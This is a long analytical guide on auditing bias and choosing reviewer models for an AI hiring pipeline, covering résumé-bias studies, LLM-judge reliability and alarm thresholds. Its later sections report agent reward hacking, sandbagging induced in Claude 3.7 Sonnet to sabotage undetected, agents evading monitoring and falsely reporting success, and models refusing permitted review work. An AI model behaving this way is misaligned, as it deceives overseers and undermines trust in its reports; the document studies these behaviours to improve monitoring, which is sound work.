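Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white ones. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues interpret these results as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. They also turned off the newer GPT models' hidden reasoning, so the results may not hold for a scorer that reasons before it answers.

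An average gap near zero can hide cases where the name changes the verdict. GPT-oss-120b has almost no gap but gave different answers in 11.7% of pairs, while Gemma has a clear gap and gave different answers in only 2.3%. Gao and colleagues treat answers at temperature 0 as fixed and did not rerun identical applications, so we can't tell how many of these differences were due to chance.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, did include such reruns. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, each with three factual sentences and one assessing how well the applicant suited the job. Changing the name barely affected the factual sentences but slightly changed the wording of the assessment, with most of the variation in a few extreme cases. When a model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the changes went in both directions and didn't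 consistently favour any group. A test that measures only a one-way gap could miss this, so the company should also report the number of differing pairs and compare it with the number from identical reruns.

Keita and colleagues tested salary estimates by making 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering both sexes and six ethnic groups. They gave these to five models, mostly older or small, each acting in two recruiter roles. In all ten combinations of model and role, the men's versions got higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average.

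But the men's versions also contained words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the women's contained words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, where they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap. A company that tests résumés differing in both ways can't tell whether the scorer prefers men or people described as technical leads.

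### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Several other audits found an advantage for women. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, always in favour of women and Black applicants. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave five models 60 résumés under 12 pairs of Japanese names, and the women's versions averaged 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale.

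*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that the direction of gender bias depended on whether the question was about hiring or pay. Across the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most models offered them less pay. The wording of the advert may matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that six small models gave women lower scores when adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive".

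| Study | What the models decided | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Phone interview | Men with GPT-3.5-turbo, women with most newer models |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview | Women |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score out of ten | Women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hiring | Women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Pay | Men, with most models |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men |
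| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Strength of job recommendation | Men, with "competitive" adverts |

The type of decision is probably part of the explanation, since Gerszberg and colleagues found opposite results for hiring and pay with the same résumés. The choice of cue also matters. Gao and colleagues' study and Keita and colleagues' study may not conflict, although GPT-4o-mini seems to favour women in the first and men in the second. When Keita and colleagues held the descriptions constant, a man's name no longer had a detectable effect on the model's salary estimates.

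The evidence on adverts is harder to interpret because Kitahara and Yamaguchi labelled applicants "Male" or "Female", which few résumés do, and the job titles changed along with the wording in their main comparison.

The company can't predict from these studies who its own pipeline favours, so it has to test its own models, prompts and adverts, separately for each type of decision.

### Do instructions to be fair help?

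Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of principles. The instructions nearly eliminated the gaps in a simple test, but the gaps returned when the prompt also included realistic details, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture. For example, Mistral Small's gap in favor of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points.

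Asking for reasons did not reliably help either. With details about Meta in the prompt, three leading models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned before answering. But the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement about fairness consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

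Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to disregard the applicant's name and sex completely. The women's advantage fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. Keita and colleagues asked models to act as a senior recruiter with fairness training. This sometimes narrowed the salary gap and sometimes widened it, compared with asking them to act as an ordinary recruiter.

Removing the name almost eliminated the gap in Hoffstedde and colleagues' study, which was inevitable because the versions differed only in the name. Real résumés contain other cues. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges over those from mostly white colleges of similar standing. Removing names can also cause models to refuse requests. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in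 which Hoffstedde and colleagues had replaced the name with a placeholder.

The scorer and decider don't need names, so the company should still hide them. It should check that the agents accept the edited files, then test cues such as colleges and clubs. If the company runs an open-weight model itself, it could also try the method Karvonen and Marks recommend. They found the patterns of internal activity that distinguish Black from white and male from female applicants, and set them to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests, though it lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points.

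### Biases that the stated reasons leave out

A reviewer that reads the worker agents' reasons will usually miss this kind of discrimination. Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it invited Black and female applicants at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than white and male applicants. For 63 résumés, changing the race or sex cue reversed the decision, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. They also searched three other models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and again found no mention. Some of the 63 reversals may have been due to chance, but the overall gap was too large for chance to explain.

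Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that searches for such unmentioned factors automatically:

1. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests factors that might affect decisions.
2. For each factor, it writes instructions for adding it to a case and removing it. A second model rejects factors whose edits would change something else too.
3. The program runs both versions of many cases and applies McNemar's test, with a stricter threshold because it tests many factors.
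4. A model checks the written reasoning in the differing pairs. The program reports a factor as an unmentioned bias if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of them.

This partly removes the need for somebody to think of a factor before testing it. The program tested seven models on three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. It found the expected effects of sex and ethnicity, but also effects of formal writing in loan applications and, for one model, of speaking Spanish in hiring. The hiring effects were about 3 to 5 points, mostly in favour of women and applicants with typically Black names.

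In one loan case, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but called it a serious concern in the rejection and said good credit outweighed it in the approval. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer that saw only one of them.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the program on a model with 40 planted hidden preferences, and it found 34. However, the program can't find a factor that the first model never suggests, and it doesn't determine whether a factor is unfair. The smaller effects are uncertain, since about a third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

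A reviewer that flags every mention of race would mostly penalise models for being open. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and it sometimes mentioned such a factor only to call it irrelevant. The reviewer should treat a mention as a reason to run matched pairs, and should also run some pairs when the answer doesn't mention a protected trait.

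### Language models as judges of biased text

A language model can still help detect text that is openly worse for one group, such as a rejection letter that is curt to disabled applicants. Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested a related problem in *AccessEval*. They wrote 234 ordinary questions, plus nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability, and gave them all to 21 models. A judge model then rated the answers for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

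Panda and colleagues validated the judge by comparing three candidate models' ratings with human ratings. The rank correlations were 0.86 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.78 for DeepSeek. They chose Qwen to save money.

These correlations show that the judges rank answers much as people do, but the estimates are probably imprecise. Their reported p-values, from 0.001 to 0.012, are what we would expect if each correlation came from only about ten data points. With ten points, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.96.

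Even a precise correlation would not rule out bias in the judge. Suppose a judge matched fair human ratings on a ten-point scale, except that it took a point off every answer about disability. If half of the answers were about disability and the ratings were evenly spread, the correlation would still be above 0.98. The human raters could also share the judge's bias, and then agreement with them would not reveal it. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have absorbed biases from its training data.

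In the main results, the judge scored the disability version at least 5% lower in 23% to 57% of pairs, depending on the model. The summary figures leave out how often it scored that version higher. Without both numbers, as in McNemar's test, readers can't tell how much of this is ordinary variation. Separate tests of average scores do support a gap, for instance in Llama 3.1 8B's answers about visual impairment. But a question about helping a blind child study may be harder to answer well than one about children in general, so a lower score isn't necessarily discrimination.

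The company should test its reviewer with matched pairs too. It could take 1,000 of the scorer's paragraphs, make two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and ask the reviewer whether the assessment is fair. If the reviewer flags only the man's copy in 40 pairs and only the woman's in 20, it has the same 2-point gap as the decider in the earlier example.

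## How to choose and combine reviewer models

A company could use any of dozens of language models as its reviewer. Some judge far better than others, but published rankings are a poor guide for choosing one because a model can do well on one kind of judging and badly on another.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models from nine companies, the newest released in March 2026. The models made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks, each of which requires a judge to choose the better of two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with the preferences of experts, who could also call a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for correctness rather than taste. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

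### Cohen's kappa

Norman and colleagues' main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is how often the judge and the human labeler agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

The reviewer from the first section caught 40 of 50 faulty decisions and wrongly flagged 95 of 950 sound ones, so it was right 89.5% of the time. It passed 86.5% of the 1,000 decisions, and 95% of the 1,000 were sound, so its verdicts would match the correct ones 82.9% of the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of only 0.39. A reviewer that never flagged anything would have a kappa of 0.

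On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives each model's rank among the 21, with its kappa in brackets.

| Model | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 (0.51) | 2 (0.84) | 1 (0.90) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (0.49) | 1 (0.88) | 4 (0.88) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 (0.49) | 13 (0.55) | 12 (0.83) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 (0.47) | 20 (0.28) | 17 (0.77) |
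| Minimax M2.7 | 17 (0.43) | 5 (0.72) | 10 (0.83) |

Ranks on MT-Bench mean little because all 21 models scored between 0.38 and 0.51, but the differences on JudgeBench are large. Llama 3.3 70B looks like a good judge on MT-Bench but is close to useless on JudgeBench. Checking a hiring decision against a résumé is more like JudgeBench, since there is usually a right answer. Norman and colleagues turned off or restricted reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so a company that leaves it on may get different results.

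They also stress that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only about half of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 84.9%. If chance agreement was about one in three, as they state, its kappa should be (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77, but they report 0.51. A kappa of 0.51 would imply raw agreement of about 67%.

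This is probably because the raw figure excludes every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa includes them. If so, excluding ties accounts for about 18 of the 34 points, by raising raw agreement from 67% to 85%, and the correction for chance accounts for the other 16. The judges would then be good at picking a clear winner but bad at recognising ties. A company should calculate both figures from the same cases, including the borderline ones.

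### Consistent but biased judges

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor the answer in one position, either first or second. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, and the bias is the distance from one half. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004, and Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 0.192. If Qwen called no ties, it chose one position about 69% of the time.

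Qwen was also the most consistent of the judges when asked the same question again, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a reliability of 0.99 and a bias of 0.125. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use terms from social science to explain that random errors make a measurement unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid. Running a reviewer several times reveals only the random errors.

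In hiring, position bias matters when the reviewer compares a rejected applicant with the weakest one the decider invited. The company should run that comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as "cannot tell". The best models' verdicts would rarely change. On JudgeBench, swapping the order changed 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and 37% of Qwen's.

### Judges that accept too much

Models also tend to be lenient judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether every piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found 7.5% of it invalid, mostly because it suggested something wrong or referred to code that wasn't there.

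The judges typically accepted over 96% of the valid items but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. If a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% reviewed 925 valid items and 75 invalid ones, it would accept 888 of the valid items and 56 of the invalid ones. The share of invalid items would fall only from 7.5% to about 6%. The judge would be right 91% of the time, but its kappa of 0.24 is a much better indication of how little the review achieves.

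Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid items (53.5%) but also accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%), so its higher rejection rate may reflect strictness more than better judgment.

These models are old (the newest is from 2025), and the test covers one task. Newer judges may be less lenient, since the strongest models in Hall and Thompson's more recent audit caught most misbehaviour. A company should still test for leniency.

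**Majority vote and minority veto.** Letting the 14 judges decide by simple majority made little difference. The majority rejected only 19.2% of the invalid items, because most of the judges were lenient. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges reject it. This rule rejected 30.9% of the invalid items and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

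All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items (the paper also gives this figure as 29%), so no voting rule could have caught them, not even one that let any single judge reject an item.

Missing verdicts also affected the veto less. About 10% of the judges' verdicts were unusable, for example because the model did not follow the required format. The majority rule needed eight "valid" votes, so each missing verdict counted against the item. A company has to decide in advance how to treat a missing verdict, and sending the file to a recruiter is safer than counting it as a pass or a fail.

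**Correcting the count.** Jain and colleagues' second remedy corrects the estimate of how many faults a worker agent makes. If g is the share of its outputs that are valid, a judge should accept this share of them:

accepted = g × (share of valid items it accepts) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid items it accepts).

If the company knows the judge's two rates from labelled data, it can solve for g. The judge above accepts 94.4% of items, so with rates of 96% and 75%, g = (0.944 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 92.5%, which is the true figure.

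With one judge, a small error in the judge's assumed accuracy can change this estimate a lot. If the company assumed that the judge accepted 97% of valid items instead of 96%, its estimate of the share of faulty outputs would rise from 7.5% to 11.7%. Jain and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the rates of all 14 judges and all 14 feedback writers at once, with the human labels as an anchor.

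| Method | Largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four judges, after repairs | 2.8 points |
| Regression with five labelled sets | 1.2 points |

The last two rows are not quite comparable. Jain and colleagues chose the veto's threshold of four votes using the same labels they scored it on, which makes the veto look better than it should. The regression with five labelled sets had only one set left to predict each time, so its "largest" error is just the error on that set, averaged over the six possible choices of set. This makes the regression look better than it should, too.

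The regression could help the hiring company compare two scorers, but it doesn't show which decisions are faulty, so it can't stop a wrong letter from going out. It also assumes a judge is equally lenient towards every worker.

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

A second reviewer helps only with faults that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both fail:

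both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, the share missed by both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the correlation is 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. In the hiring example, with 50 faulty decisions, adding the second reviewer would reduce the number missed from 10 to 2 if the misses were independent, but only to 6 if the correlation were 0.5.

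The formula also shows that the second reviewer does not have to be very good. If it misses half the faults, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first reviewer's, the share that both miss is also 12%.

The gain also depends on how the company combines the verdicts. The table is for two hypothetical reviewers that each catch 80% of faults and wrongly flag 10% of sound decisions. Their misses are as strongly correlated as their false alarms.

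| Rule | Catch rate if independent | False alarms if independent | Catch rate at correlation 0.5 | False alarms at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Flag if either does | 96% | 19% | 88% | 14.5% |
| Flag only if both do | 64% | 1% | 72% | 5.5% |

A veto rule flags a decision when either reviewer flags it. If the two reviewers are independent, this nearly doubles the false alarms compared with using one reviewer. "How to set the alarm threshold" covers the consequences of false alarms when most decisions are sound.

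### How similar are models' errors?

Real models' errors are strongly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the two models came from different companies.

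Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because Kim and colleagues defined an error as the model's rating minus one human rating. An unusual human rating would therefore make both models seem to err in the same direction.

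Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on a task close to the contradiction check, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

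A panel of k = 9 judges with an average error correlation φ of 0.39 is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

On the first dataset, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed on the first dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel's nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

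Using reviewer models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. Gorbett and colleagues tested probes that read 15 open-weight models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

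Different kinds of models may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with TypeSafe's Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, and Decider, a similar model from Perplexity. On Jev's most confident errors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong verdict in 96% of cases, about twice the rate expected if errors were independent. For Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%.

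Rao and Callison-Burch then tried having Jev or Decider judge everything and pass only doubtful cases to a language model. This gave no clear gain in accuracy over the best single judge (2.7 points at most), and neither did pooling several judges' verdicts. A good reason to use the first method is that it often matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

The instructions may cause some of these shared errors. In six of the seven datasets with graded ratings, Jev and all three language models were stricter than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the models' instructions. If recruiters count a part-time year as a full year of experience and nobody tells the reviewer models, every model might flag the same sound decisions. Stating the convention in the prompt might fix this, whereas adding another model wouldn't.

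### Models that favour their own work

A reviewer may be especially lenient towards the scorer if both are the same model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. The study counted how often each judge wrongly passed outputs that had failed a criterion.

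On the coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve failing code if it had written the code itself than if an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B, which could be chance. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in this test, at 97%, so it made few errors, but a disproportionate share were on its own code. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing code will probably misunderstand it again when checking the code, so the result need not mean that GPT-5 recognised its own code and preferred it.

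A majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference bias on the text criteria but didn't remove it. Voting may therefore be useful even where it isn't much more accurate than the best single judge.

The bias often extends to related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical questions, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher on average than other judges did. One of those two answers was the judge's own, so the test can't separate a preference for related models from self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted.

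A company should therefore check whether its reviewer favours the scorer, rather than assume that it does. The simplest check is to compare how often the reviewer catches the scorer's faults with how often it catches similar faults by an unrelated model.

### Can a model check its own work?

The cheapest option is to have the worker agent review its own output. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its review fixes 5 wrong answers but spoils 8 right ones, its score falls to 77.

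*AhaPro* (2026) summarises later work that found ways around this. Tyen and colleagues showed in 2024 that models correct reasoning better when somebody tells them where the error is. This is a good reason for the reviewer to quote the conflicting lines instead of asking the worker to check everything again. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself.

Newer models are better at correcting errors in their reasoning without special help. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of a range of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*). But a planted error is probably easier to spot than one the model would make itself. Li (2026), cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that stronger models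 correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, because the errors they still make are deeper.

Where the model sees its work also matters. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui et al., 2025) found that models can correct an error in someone else's text but miss the same error in their own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) had ten models rate the same action both later in the conversation where they had produced it and in a new conversation. The models tended to rate it as safer and more correct in the original conversation.

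In a coding test, a model rating its own code in a new conversation separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). It did worse in the original conversation, scoring 0.92 when it rated the code in a later reply and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files when they reviewed it in the original conversation rather than a new one. More reasoning did not reliably help. Telling a model in a new conversation that the work was its own had little effect, so the leniency seems to come mostly from the original conversation.

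If the company must use one model for both jobs, it should at least start a new session for the review. It should also test the reviewer on the worker's real outputs, in the setup it will use in practice. Khullar and colleagues found that models were much less lenient towards actions by other models or people than towards their own, so a test on ready-made examples can make self-review look safer than it is.

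*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using a neutral prompt to have a critic flag only errors it can specifically identify, without writing a new answer. Because checking is separate from rewriting, a correct answer can't be replaced just because of a vague doubt.

### A procedure for choosing

1. *Collect labelled cases from the company's own pipeline.* A reasonable start is 100 faulty decisions and 200 sound ones. If only 5% of decisions are faulty, finding 100 would mean auditing about 2,000, so the company will probably have to plant some of the faults, for example by changing the reader's figure. It should count these separately from the real ones because they may be easier to catch.

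2. *Write down what counts as a fault.* Two people should label each case independently, using the same definitions that the reviewer will get. This sounds obvious, but Chehbouni and colleagues describe three papers that compared models with the same human ratings of how fluent summaries were. One gave the models no definition of fluency, another used its own, and all three used rating scales that the human raters had not used.

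3. *Take out everything that a program or an outside source can settle.* A date calculator can add up years of experience, a solver can find contradictions (see "How to check agents' stated beliefs for contradictions"), and a former employer can confirm a job. These checks have errors too, but they are less likely to share a language model's blind spots. The models then only need to handle what is left, such as whether the scorer's reasons support its rating.

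4. *Test several models on the remaining faults.* The company should record the catch rate and the false-alarm rate for each type of fault, run each case at least three times in new sessions, and swap the order in any comparison. With 100 faults, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between models mean nothing. The company should choose the model on half of the cases and measure its rates on the other half, since the winner of a close contest will usually have been a little lucky.

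5. *Add a second reviewer only if it catches what the first one misses.* Suppose reviewer A misses 20 of 100 faults, B misses 25 and C misses 35. B looks like the better partner, but if A and B both miss 18 of the same faults while A and C both miss only 9, then C is far more useful. The company should also count the sound decisions that only C flags, because recruiters will have to read those files too.

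A company without labelled cases can detect some shared errors with a method from Gorbett and colleagues. The company asks each reviewer, in separate sessions, whether a rejection follows the job rule and whether it breaks the rule. If both reviewers answer "yes" to both questions for 6 of 100 files, they share at least 6 errors. The true number may be much higher, because the method misses files where both reviewers make the same wrong judgement consistently across the two questions. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with models' written answers, the method detected 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset.

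## How to set the alarm threshold

A reviewer can give each decision a suspicion score, say from 0 to 10, instead of a "pass" or "flag". The company chooses a threshold, and every decision that scores at or above it goes to a recruiter. A lower threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. The best setting depends on how common faults are, how serious a missed fault is and how many files the recruiters have time to read.

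### Why most flags can be wrong

Say the pipeline makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 1% of them are faulty. A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would catch 80 of the 100 faulty decisions and miss 20. It would also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 sound decisions. Only 80 of its 575 flags, or about one in seven, would be right.

The same reviewer looks much better when faults are more common:

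| | 1% faulty | 2% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 80 | 160 | 800 |
| Faults missed | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| False alarms | 495 | 490 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 25% | 64% |
| Share of passed decisions that are faulty | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. When faults are rare, lowering f helps most. At a base rate of 1%, a perfect catch rate would raise the share of correct flags only from 14% to 17%, but halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 24%.

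Low base rates are realistic for some agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and of overstating success in about another 2%. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. A hiring pipeline has different faults, so the company has to measure its own base rate.

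### What tests on agents' transcripts found

METR (2025) built a set of labelled transcripts called MALT to test how well language models detect misbehaviour by agents. It contains 10,919 runs on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these runs and found relevant behaviour in 1,676. Most of it related to reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to score well without doing the task as intended, or sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs worse than it can.

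The reward hacking occurred naturally, but METR had to induce most of the sandbagging. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage or refuse tasks without getting caught, then had another model remove any mention of these instructions from Claude's reasoning.

METR estimated that its staff had time to deal with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the behaviour is. In the reviewed transcripts, 62% contained some relevant behaviour, so 96% of the flags from a monitor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would be correct. METR warns against treating the frequencies in MALT as base rates. In the hiring example, where the problem is rarer, only 14% of flags are correct with the same catch and false-alarm rates.

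Hall and Thompson reran the test in October 2026, after METR relied on AI analysts to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They used two of the original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

Detection of sandbagging therefore barely improved in a year. The improvement on reward hacking may not be due to newer models. GPT-5, which was already METR's best monitor in 2025, caught 98% of reward hacking in the rerun, according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so some of the difference could be chance.

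Sandbagging is probably harder to detect than reward hacking because it may leave no sign in what an agent does. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, the monitors caught less sandbagging but about as much reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so they could compare the results. A company that upgrades its reviewer could run into the same refusals.

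Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, which covers risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They conclude that current auditors are not good enough when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

### Estimating how common faults are

The results support the first part of that conclusion, because even the strongest auditors missed about a fifth of the sandbagging. The second part is right only if people check some of the auditor's verdicts.

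A company could try to estimate the base rate from the number of flags alone:

b = (share flagged − f) / (c − f).

With 575 flags in 10,000 decisions, this gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 4.5% instead of 5%, the result is 1.7%, and at 5.5% it is 0.3%. Few companies will know their false-alarm rate that precisely.

Checking random samples of both the flagged and the passed decisions is safer. For example, recruiters might find 28 faults in 200 of the 575 flagged decisions, which suggests about 80 faults among all the flags. If they also find 2 faults in 1,000 of the 9,425 passed decisions, that suggests about 19 more, for an estimated total of 99 faults in 10,000 decisions, or about 1%. Reading these 1,200 files gives an estimate about as precise as reading 2,500 picked at random from all the decisions, because most of the faults are among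 the few decisions the reviewer flagged.

Managers can use this estimate to tell whether a new scorer has made the pipeline worse, but it doesn't help the applicants whose faulty rejections the reviewer let through.

### Choosing a threshold from costs and hours

Reading a flagged file is worthwhile if

p × M > R,

where p is the probability that the decision is faulty, M is the cost of missing a fault and R is the cost of reading the file. Say a recruiter needs 15 minutes at $40 an hour, so R is $10, and the company puts the cost of a missed fault at $400. A flag is then worth reading if it has more than a 2.5% chance of being right. One correct flag in seven is far above that, so a large majority of false alarms is not in itself a reason to raise the threshold.

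The company should measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at several thresholds and compare the total costs. Models' scores aren't reliable enough to have the reviewer estimate p for each file and flag everything above 2.5%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested models that look for errors in economics papers and found their confidence scores too poorly calibrated to decide when human review is unnecessary. METR's monitors mostly gave scores at one end of the scale or the other.

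Here is an invented budget for 10,000 decisions a month with a base rate of 1%:

| Flag at a score of | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Hours of review | Cost of review | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 60% | 1% | 159 | 40 | $1,590 | $16,000 | $17,590 |
| 7 or more | 80% | 5% | 575 | 144 | $5,750 | $8,000 | $13,750 |
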